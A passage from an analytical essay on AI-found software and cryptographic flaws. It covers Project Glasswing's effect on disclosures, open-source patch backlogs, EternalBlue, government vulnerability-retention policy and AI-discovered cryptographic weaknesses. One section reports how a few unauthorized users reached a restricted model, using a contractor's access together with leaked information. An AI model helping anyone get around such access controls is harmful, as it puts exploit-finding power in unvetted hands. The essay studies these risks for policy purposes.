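Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, has made the most thorough attempt to measure how access affected the number of flaws firms published. His study compares 13 firms with access, the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms could not have joined because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models in September 2025. For each group, Mosk measured how the number of published flaws changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after. If that number would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth at the Glasswing firms is the effect of access.

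On that assumption, access raised the number of flaws that the firms published by about 120%, adding roughly 36 a month to the 29 or so that each firm had been publishing. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not trivial. The number that the firms' own security teams found rose from about four a month per firm to 32, and the typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not clearing out old reports.

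Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because most are much smaller and they work under different disclosure rules. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened those rules around the launch and found none. He also repeated the analysis with a pretend launch date one year earlier and found no effect. He then compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. Over the two months it covers, the increase was only about 40%, with more statistical uncertainty. The gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months than later, so the two results are compatible.

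In another check, Mosk separates the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February but Chinese firms couldn't use either. This lowers the increase from Mythos Preview to about 63%, so the headline figure of 120% seems to reflect access to Anthropic's models in general as well as access to the restricted one.

The results on attacks are more encouraging but easier to misread, because the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited fell relative to other firms, while the number did not change. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share already being exploited on the day of publication, which Mosk counts as zero-days, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese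 firms and about 60% relative to the large firms elsewhere.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose that firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If an AI search adds 1,000 flaws that no attacker was using, the share falls to 0.7% even though the search hasn't prevented any attacks. Mosk attributes the decline mainly to this kind of dilution and calls it suggestive rather than established. The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling.

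So the study provides some evidence against the fear that publishing thousands of extra flaws would set off a wave of attacks, though it doesn't show that Glasswing stopped attacks. The harm from attacks after an announcement, which was central to Rescorla's argument, seems to have been small here, at least for large companies in the first three months after publication.

Exploitation might not stay low. The number of Glasswing flaws with published working attack code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large firms outside China, roughly in line with the number of flaws. Attackers didn't use the additional options, which Mosk thinks is consistent with their having limited capacity and picking the most profitable targets. If AI gives them more capacity, they could return to flaws they had passed over, on any machine whose owner still hasn't installed the fix.

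Prevention would also take time to appear in the data, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months. Mosk could also date an attack only from when somebody reported it. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first report typically came 175 days after the flaw was published, while for those in Glasswing firms' products it typically came the same day. Only eight Chinese flaws in the main comparison period had a known attack within three months, which is a very small baseline.

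The study's most serious limits come from gaps in public records. Mosk could see when a maker released a fix but not whether anyone installed it, so the study measures the work of software companies rather than the safety of computers in use. He also couldn't see unpublished findings. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, while the 13 firms published about 470 extra flaws a month. The two figures cover different groups, but at that rate it would take nearly two years to publish 10,000. Makers fixed the flaws in the study as quickly as before, but the study can't show how many others were still unfixed.

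### The backlog

The public figures for open-source software show a long queue of findings not yet marked as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, has tracked the queue since the project's launch. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity reports that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed on November 2, 15 more than in September. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not responded to the magazine's request for comment when the article appeared.

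VulnCheck's count understates how quickly maintainers fixed the flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard shows a higher total, 629, because it includes every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, even if they never replied. The total was 421 when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked it in September, so maintainers had fixed about 200 more flaws in two months, rather than the 15 that VulnCheck's count suggests.

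Even by Anthropic's figures, the backlog is growing. In late May the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to dashboard text that Openwall (2026) quotes. That left about 1,500 without a known fix. By November almost 4,500 had no known fix, although the share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%.

Some of those reports are wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, assessed most of a batch of 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's accuracy figure of 94.2% applies only to the findings that outside firms checked, and it counts as correct any real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't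 intend to fix. The true backlog of dangerous flaws must be considerably smaller than 4,500, but nobody knows by how much.

Anthropic attributes the backlog of unreviewed reports to a shortage of people. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000. The new service sends unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who want them, which speeds up delivery but leaves the maintainers to sort good reports from bad. In the spring, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

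The delay is much shorter when the people who receive a finding own the code and employ staff to fix it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox. Companies that used a weaker, publicly available Claude model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain a library that thousands of companies use for free have no such staff. At the launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Maintainers can also use a model to write patches, but since the backlog is of flaws waiting to be fixed, spending a larger share on people's time might have improved security more.

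While a finding waits, somebody else may discover the flaw. Maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and in some of those cases somebody else had presumably found the flaw first, as often happens with Linux. These discoverers were evidently friendly, since they helped to fix the flaw, but a hostile party could have found it during the same wait. VulnCheck sees another sign of outside discovery in the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. The increase is weak evidence, because Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug.

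Searching far faster than flaws can be repaired is hard to justify, since a finding that nobody will fix for a year can leak before then. Anthropic could reduce the problem by searching each project only as fast as its maintainers can respond. The best argument for going faster is that a broad search shows which flaws are worst, so maintainers can fix those first. Anthropic does give priority to serious flaws. So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic.

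### The unauthorized users

Anthropic's restriction on the model failed on the first day. Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

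The group could give the model tasks and still had access when the story appeared, but it reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. The reports don't mention any theft of the model's weights or of information about the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said that such a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have had access, but the only evidence he offered was the ease of the first breach.

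Access to the searcher and access to its findings carry different risks. Someone who can use the searcher can run it on any program, including ones that no defender has examined, but has to wait for results and work out which are real. The company can also watch for suspicious requests and cut the user off. A stolen finding is useful immediately and nobody can take it back, although it loses most of its value once people install the fix. In the illustrative model, a stolen list raises the chance of a leak (*L*) for the flaws on it, while unauthorized use of the searcher raises the chance of unaided discovery (*p*) for every flaw it can find. Unauthorized use therefore makes further defensive searching more worthwhile.

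### Whose software gets fixed

Restricting the model also meant choosing whom to protect. All twelve launch partners were headquartered in the United States, and firms in China and Russia couldn't take part. Mosk compares this to an export control imposed by a private company, and warns that if restricted releases become normal, the security of a country's software will depend on whether its firms are allowed to use the best models.

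Governments can restrict access further. On June 12 Anthropic shut off two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A hospital or power company in an allied country that relied on such a model for its defenses would have lost access that day.

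Leaving out Chinese firms harms other countries too. Most of the flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited were in routers and cameras, which criminals assemble into large networks of infected devices. People all over the world own such equipment, and criminals can use the networks to attack anyone.

The first argument for restriction is that there was no safe alternative in April. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like this, so a general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders. The independent programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry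 within two days, so after a general release, flaws found by Chinese firms would probably have reached the state before most users had a fix.

Schneier is more skeptical of Anthropic's motives. He notes that Mythos Preview was very expensive to run, that the company seemed to lack the computing resources for a general release, and that hinting at dangerous abilities helps a company's valuation. He may be right, but the restriction could still have been sensible.

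A company can also share repairs without sharing the model. Anthropic's scans of open-source software help foreign users because anyone, including people in China, can install a new version of Linux or Firefox. Outside researchers also provide some help. Mosk estimates that, after the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They also seem to have reported more in Chinese products, though that estimate is based on few people. None of this helps protect the private code of a company that has neither the model nor much attention from researchers.

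### The short run and the long run

Schneier expects AI to make hacking worse before it makes software safer. In the short run, attackers and defenders both find more flaws, but finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one. Many devices can't accept patches, and many owners of the rest don't install them. The backlog at the open-source projects supports this part of his forecast. Mosk's figures on attacks, however, suggest the damage had not reached the Glasswing firms by the autumn.

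Schneier thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run, because a flaw that Mozilla has removed from Firefox is gone for good, and developers will eventually use AI to find and fix flaws in every program before they release it. His prediction resembles the later phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and depends on the same condition, that people fix most of the flaws they find. It also assumes that old equipment gradually goes out of use, which could take decades in factories and power plants.

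He also expects similar searches to spread to other complicated systems of rules. Just as software has flaws, tax law has loopholes, and he is confident that investment banks are already secretly using AI to look for them. A software company can release a patch within days, but a defender's lead of six to twelve months would help very little with tax law, because a legislature usually needs years to amend a tax code and the people who profit from a loophole will lobby to keep it open.

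## EternalBlue: a secret stock of flaws that was stolen

Nobody has reported a theft of the findings from Project Glasswing. The best-documented theft of a comparable collection happened about a decade earlier at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American government systems. The agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited the flaw to break into computers. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

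In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering the agency's hacking tools online. Who they were and how they got the tools is still not publicly known. According to the Post, the agency warned Microsoft once it learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools. The main events then followed within four months:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
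| March 14 | Microsoft releases a fix for the versions of Windows it still supports | 0 |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and other Windows tools | 31 |
| May 12 | WannaCry starts to spread | 59 |
| June 27 | NotPetya starts to spread | 105 |

WannaCry locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within two days, and the White House soon put the number of infected machines at over 300,000. The cyber-risk modeling company Cyence estimated the cost at up to $4 billion, while other estimates at the time were in the hundreds of millions. In England, the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and the health department later estimated that it cost the service £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North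 Korea.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no real way to get their data back. Microsoft saw it first in Ukraine, on more than 12,500 machines, and then in 64 other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

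### A fix that many people had not installed

Both attacks used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so most of the harm happened after the fix was released but before organizations had installed it. The health service's central technology body had sent alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the fix. According to the National Audit Office, every infected organization was running either Windows without the fix or a version Microsoft no longer supported, and the health department had no formal way to check who had acted on the alerts.

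Some users couldn't have installed the fix, because Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and offered a free fix for it only after WannaCry had started. But XP seems to have accounted for few of the infections. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available for two months. NotPetya also had other ways to spread within an organization, so one unprotected computer could endanger others that had the fix. The $10 billion therefore doesn't measure what EternalBlue alone cost.

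The late warning still helped a lot. If the Shadow Brokers had published everything in August 2016, every Windows machine would have been exposed, including those of the most careful owners. When they later published the tools, Microsoft said it had already fixed the flaws behind nine of the twelve it examined, and the other three didn't work on any version it supported. An organization that loses a vulnerability map can give a similar warning only if it notices the theft and has a good record of what was on the map.

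An earlier warning would probably have helped more. If the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, for example, owners would have had five years to install the fix instead of two months, and many of the computers in use by 2017 would have come with it. WannaCry's makers might have found another flaw, but they would not have had the obvious source of a finished, reliable tool.

### Another group had related tools first

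The agency's work also reached other people by routes other than publication. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye had used a version of one of the agency's tools since at least March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the tools they had. US prosecutors and private researchers have linked Buckeye to China. The group used the tool to spy on organizations in Hong Kong, Belgium and a few other places.

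As far as Symantec could tell, Buckeye didn't have EternalBlue itself. It got in through two related Windows flaws. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017, in the same set of updates that fixed the flaw EternalBlue exploited, and the other only in March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely observed an attack that used the agency's tools and built its own version from that. It considered theft from a badly secured server, or help from an insider, less likely. Symantec inferred this from the tools' design and had no direct evidence of how Buckeye got them. If the inference is right, a flaw can leak even when the agency's files are secure, because the target can learn about it from each attack.

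### For and against keeping flaws

The government argues that keeping some flaws produces intelligence it can't easily get in other ways. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote in 2014 that disclosing a flaw could mean giving up a chance to stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American intellectual property. Other states keep flaws too, and they wouldn't stop if the United States did. It also seems to be fairly rare for someone else to find the same flaw, so a kept flaw may stay secret for years.

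The argument against keeping flaws secret is that nearly everyone uses the same software. A flaw in Windows exposes American hospitals as much as foreign ministries, and an agency that keeps it secret gets the intelligence while other people bear most of the risk. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. Even Daniel thought that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would be against the national interest.

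The risk of a leak accumulates over the years, as the risk of rediscovery does. Assuming a stock has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance is about 23% over five years and 40% over ten. With rediscovery included, at RAND's estimate of 5.7% a year, the chance of losing the secret within five years is about 42%. An agency that reviewed the flaw one year at a time could find the risk acceptable at every review and still face that five-year risk.

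EternalBlue was both unusually valuable and unusually dangerous because it worked on an enormous number of computers. People outside the agency don't know what it learned using EternalBlue, so they can't say whether the intelligence was worth the damage. But the damage was large enough that the burden of proof should be on those who would keep a flaw like this secret for five years.

### How the US government decides

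The procedure for such decisions is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different departments. It dates from around 2010. In November 2017, after the two attacks, the White House published a charter that sets out the steps:

1. An agency that finds or acquires a flaw checks whether it is new and not publicly known. If so, the agency submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
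2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and whether they agree.
3. If a member objects, specialists from the agencies concerned meet within seven business days and try to settle the matter.
4. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus, or by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, the CIA, Treasury and Commerce. A member that disagrees can take the decision to the National Security Council.
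5. If the decision is to disclose, the maker should hear within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The charter favors disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding reason to use the flaw. Members have to consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, and whether the maker is likely to release a fix and users to install it. They also have to consider how likely hostile parties are to discover the flaw or learn of it in some other way, which covers both rediscovery and leaks. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, and consider whether some other method would do. They also consider relations with industry and allies. The charter gives these factors no weights, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite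 decisions.

The process also has exemptions. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can keep a flaw out of it, for example when an agency buys a tool from a seller who insists on secrecy. Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report each year on how many flaws the agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review.

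The public gets only a short appendix. The latest one published, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, comes from the ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered, so about a quarter had stayed secret for some time first. The number kept secret isn't public, so 39 could be most of the total or a small part of it.

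The intelligence agencies also don't know how many of the 39 flaws the makers later fixed, because they don't collect that information. This is a strange omission six years after WannaCry, because without that information the agencies can't tell whether their decisions to disclose are working.

Disclosure rates can also mislead. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. EternalBlue would count as a disclosure by that measure, since the agency eventually told Microsoft about it.

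### Flaws found by AI

The charter makes no distinction between flaws found by people and flaws found by AI, so on paper an agency that discovered a new flaw with an AI model would have to submit it. It isn't publicly known whether any agency has done so, or whether the charter has been revised since 2017. In September, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the process. The steps above suggest why, since a board that debates individual flaws can probably handle dozens a year, while a search like Glasswing's can produce thousands of candidates in a month.

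On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry, in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention the older process, the VEP. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for flaws, find and confirm flaws itself, and help distribute patches. The order also invites AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

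The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was already operating when the administration announced it in July (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

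Its purpose is to get flaws fixed, but the order doesn't specify what an agency may do with a flaw before a fix exists. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes standard procedures for reporting flaws, complained that the order sets no path for disclosing what the models find, and that the 30-day window gets laboratories used to notifying the government before they notify defenders. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* concluded that the NSA and others would end up controlling the flaws. That goes further than the order, which directs the clearinghouse to get flaws fixed, but nothing in the text stops the NSA from using a flaw it learns about this way. The VEP might not apply either, because its charter exempts flaws found through security research if the finder intends to disclose them quickly.

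Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* warns that an overreaction to models like Claude Mythos Preview would give more control to the state, the one legitimate actor with a reason to use such models to make the world less secure. But the state also has the strongest reason to fix flaws in its own hospitals and power stations, so whether it fixes or exploits a flaw depends on which agency sees it first.

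AI may weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. Ofonagoro (2026) argues in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that it could reduce the pool of flaws available to governments. If several people now find the same Linux bug on the same day, a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited is less likely to stay secret for five years, and an agency that keeps it gains less intelligence for the risk it takes. Agencies can also use AI to look for replacements. An agency that can replace a flaw easily has less to lose by disclosing it, but it could instead build a larger stock.

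### China's two-day rule

Under a rule in force since September 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must receive reports of flaws within two days, so the state learns of them much earlier in the disclosure process. Mosk adds that the same regulations forbid researchers to publish details before a fix exists, or to share them with any overseas organization except the product's maker.

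In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used widely around the world, and reported it to the maintainers. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with other government bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the new rule was a likely reason. The timing fits, but Chinese hackers were getting better at finding flaws anyway, so this evidence is only suggestive.

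For a foreign government or company that regards the Chinese state as hostile, the rule makes a leak almost certain for any flaw it covers. In the illustrative model, this counts the same as a public announcement, so the case for searching depends on fixing the flaw before Chinese hackers use it. Two days is rarely enough to write a fix, let alone install it. A Chinese company that trusts its government has a smaller problem, but the ministry's database still gives foreign spies one place to look for unfixed flaws in thousands of products.

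The American arrangements are voluntary, and the VEP covers only flaws that the government itself finds or acquires. That is an important legal difference, but it matters less in practice if AI companies routinely tell the US government first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they found. Each agency that receives a finding could leak it, and intelligence agencies also have a use for it. Telling a government can still be worthwhile, since it may be the only body able to organize a repair across a whole economy. It would probably be safest to give the details first to whoever can write the fix, and to intelligence agencies only if the repair needs their help.

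Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, calls for governments, software makers and emergency services to coordinate disclosure and patching across borders (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). That would help users everywhere, but it would require states to share findings that some would like to keep secret.

### A stock kept for attack

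The NSA's collection had a different purpose from a defensive vulnerability map. EternalBlue was useful to the agency only while Microsoft didn't know about the flaw, so the agency had a reason to delay the repair. A defender wants each flaw repaired as soon as possible. A defender also doesn't need to use the findings against anyone, which avoids the kind of exposure that probably helped Buckeye.

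Mosk notes that Mythos Preview returns a working attack along with its report, to prove that the flaw is real. If a defender keeps those attacks, a thief could get working tools much like those the Shadow Brokers got from the NSA. A defensive map that contained only descriptions would be harder to use, because turning a description into an attack takes skill.

A list of flaws compiled for defense is also safer only to the extent that people fix the flaws on it, and fixes are coming slowly for those that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects. Anyone who stole that backlog could use the unfixed flaws in attacks, even though Anthropic had meant to get them fixed.

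## The cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

The flaws in Project Glasswing's backlog and in the NSA's stolen collection were mistakes in particular programs, which their makers could correct. In 2026 AI models also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and shows who sent them. A patch can't fix a weakness in the mathematics, so the weak method has to be replaced in every program and device that uses it. This takes years and comes too late to protect some secrets.

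### What public-key cryptography rests on

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the user never shares. A stranger can use the public key to lock a message that only the private key will unlock. The private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A phone checks such a signature to make sure that an update came from the manufacturer. Cryptography also protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

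The two keys are mathematically related, so in principle anyone could work out the private key from the public one, but the encryption is secure if doing so would take too long. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers almost instantly, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the primes from the product would take impractically long. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard. People believe they are because mathematicians have looked for fast methods for decades without finding any.

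*Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) explains that this leaves public-key methods exposed because they have a lot of mathematical structure, which a new discovery could exploit. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the older public-key methods, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography, according to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, is a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers. The main post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Those problems, too, are only believed to be hard.

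### Why the repair takes years

A software maker can fix one program by sending its users a patch, but replacing a cryptographic method is harder because both ends of a conversation have to support the new one. A bank can't drop the old method until its customers' phones support the replacement. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA tells organizations to list every place where they use public-key cryptography, modernize the systems that manage keys, and decide what to do about equipment that can't accept updates. Some of that equipment will have to be scrapped. Making the list can itself be a big job, because programs often get their cryptography from libraries that other people wrote.

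Replacing the method also does nothing for messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA said in December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it later, in a notice that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes. People planning for quantum computers use a simple rule for this. Let *s* be the number of years a message has to stay secret, *m* the number of years until the replacement is complete, and *t* the number of years until a hostile party can break the old method. Some messages will become readable while they are still sensitive if

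*s* + *m* > *t*

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs four years to replace its cryptography. The old method then has to remain secure for 24 years. If attackers can break it five years from now, a record the hospital sends today will still need 15 more years of secrecy. Finishing the replacement in one year instead of four would protect three more years of records, but not those sent before the replacement was finished.

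In the illustrative model, a recorded message has no chance of repair, so a defensive search can only increase the risk to it. The case for searching for cryptographic weaknesses therefore depends on protecting messages that people haven't sent yet.

Signatures are easier to protect, because someone who learns to forge them in 2032 gains little from having copied old ones in 2026, provided devices have stopped trusting the old method by then. This is probably why a US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, but until 2031 for signatures. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports these deadlines and a 2035 deadline for agencies to finish everything else.

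### Three separate results

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that experts had examined HAWK for two years. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in the underlying mathematics. For the smallest test version, this cut the number of operations needed to recover a private key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, and no further repair was needed because HAWK was only a candidate.

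On November 30, Anthropic published results on the lattice problems behind the new standards, after first showing them to outside cryptographers and the US government. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes the results as a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer of astronomical proportions. The attack would take more computation than previously known attacks, so nobody has to replace anything because of it. Anthropic nevertheless said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind the main standards use.

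The timing was awkward because governments were urging everyone to adopt those standards. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to keep to their existing timetables. That advice seems right, since a theoretical attack that is less efficient than existing ones hardly justifies staying with older methods that are known to be weaker. However, the attack is a good reason to build systems whose owners can replace the cryptography again without rebuilding everything.

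The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are unrelated to the lattice results and affect cryptography now in use. The companies haven't named the affected methods, and they haven't said how much an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, which might help a rival judge how capable a model has to be to find such weaknesses. They added that they are strengthening the safeguards on their models, including internal models, to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

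The companies revealed less about weaknesses that would be more disruptive to repair. They could discuss HAWK freely because nobody depended on it. They gave reviewers a few weeks with the lattice results, and they may withhold the details of the December findings for years.

### From rumors to a joint statement

Speculation began before any announcement. At its peak, according to Caputo and colleagues, people claimed that AI models were close to settling P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Some of the accounts of events below come from *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) and *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026).

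| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November | Anthropic privately shows its lattice results to several cryptographers |
| November 26 | *Nature* publishes a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough |
| November 28 | The Guardian reports rumors of important findings at leading AI companies |
| November 29 | An Anthropic employee denies having hinted at a discovery |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes the lattice results, and outside reviewers find no practical break |
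| December 2 | The NSA urges faster replacement, while a statement from three US agencies plays down the immediate danger |
| December 3 | The NCSC confirms a separate discovery, and the Financial Times reports that AI companies made it |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the government's warning referred to their findings |

The discoverers' identities stayed secret for one day after the first official warning. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies' statement confirmed what the newspaper had already reported.

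### How silence and precaution became signals

Some observers had become suspicious weeks earlier because of what the AI companies had not published. In October Birch said that OpenAI's list of 376 mathematical papers included none on cryptography, though cryptography is a branch of mathematics. He asked why a company that could break important cryptography would tell anyone.

He compared the situation to the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers had read it and wanted the Americans to see it, but a complaint to Germany would have revealed that they could read its messages. So they made it look as if the text had leaked from the Mexican telegraph company. Anyone who can break a code likewise has a reason to hide that ability, whether to protect the public or to keep reading other people's messages.

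A laboratory's silence can suggest that it has found something dangerous, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory holds a dangerous result. If it does, the chance that it publishes nothing on cryptography is 90%. If it doesn't, the chance is still 30%, because its researchers may be busy with something else. On seeing no papers, the observer should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. This is weak evidence, but anyone can get it for free. A laboratory could avoid giving it away by delaying all its cryptographic results, including the harmless ones, by the same number of months.

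Cook noticed the same gap on November 28 but gave a reason not to infer too much from it. Proving something that mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't break any encryption. An attack needs a new idea, and a long list of proofs is weak evidence that a model can find one. This was a fair point about the proofs, but the HAWK result had already shown that a model could find a new attack. A week later the two companies confirmed the suspicion. The suspicion may still have been premature in October, since nobody outside the companies knows whether they had made the discoveries by then.

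Precautions also attracted attention. In late November a website appeared for the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 members from universities and industry. The group advises people on how to disclose a break, inform those affected and plan for recovery. Its site listed one statement, marked "Forthcoming". Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the site, and many readers took this as a sign that something terrible was coming. Weis then said the group was independent of Anthropic and his post was not meant as a hint.

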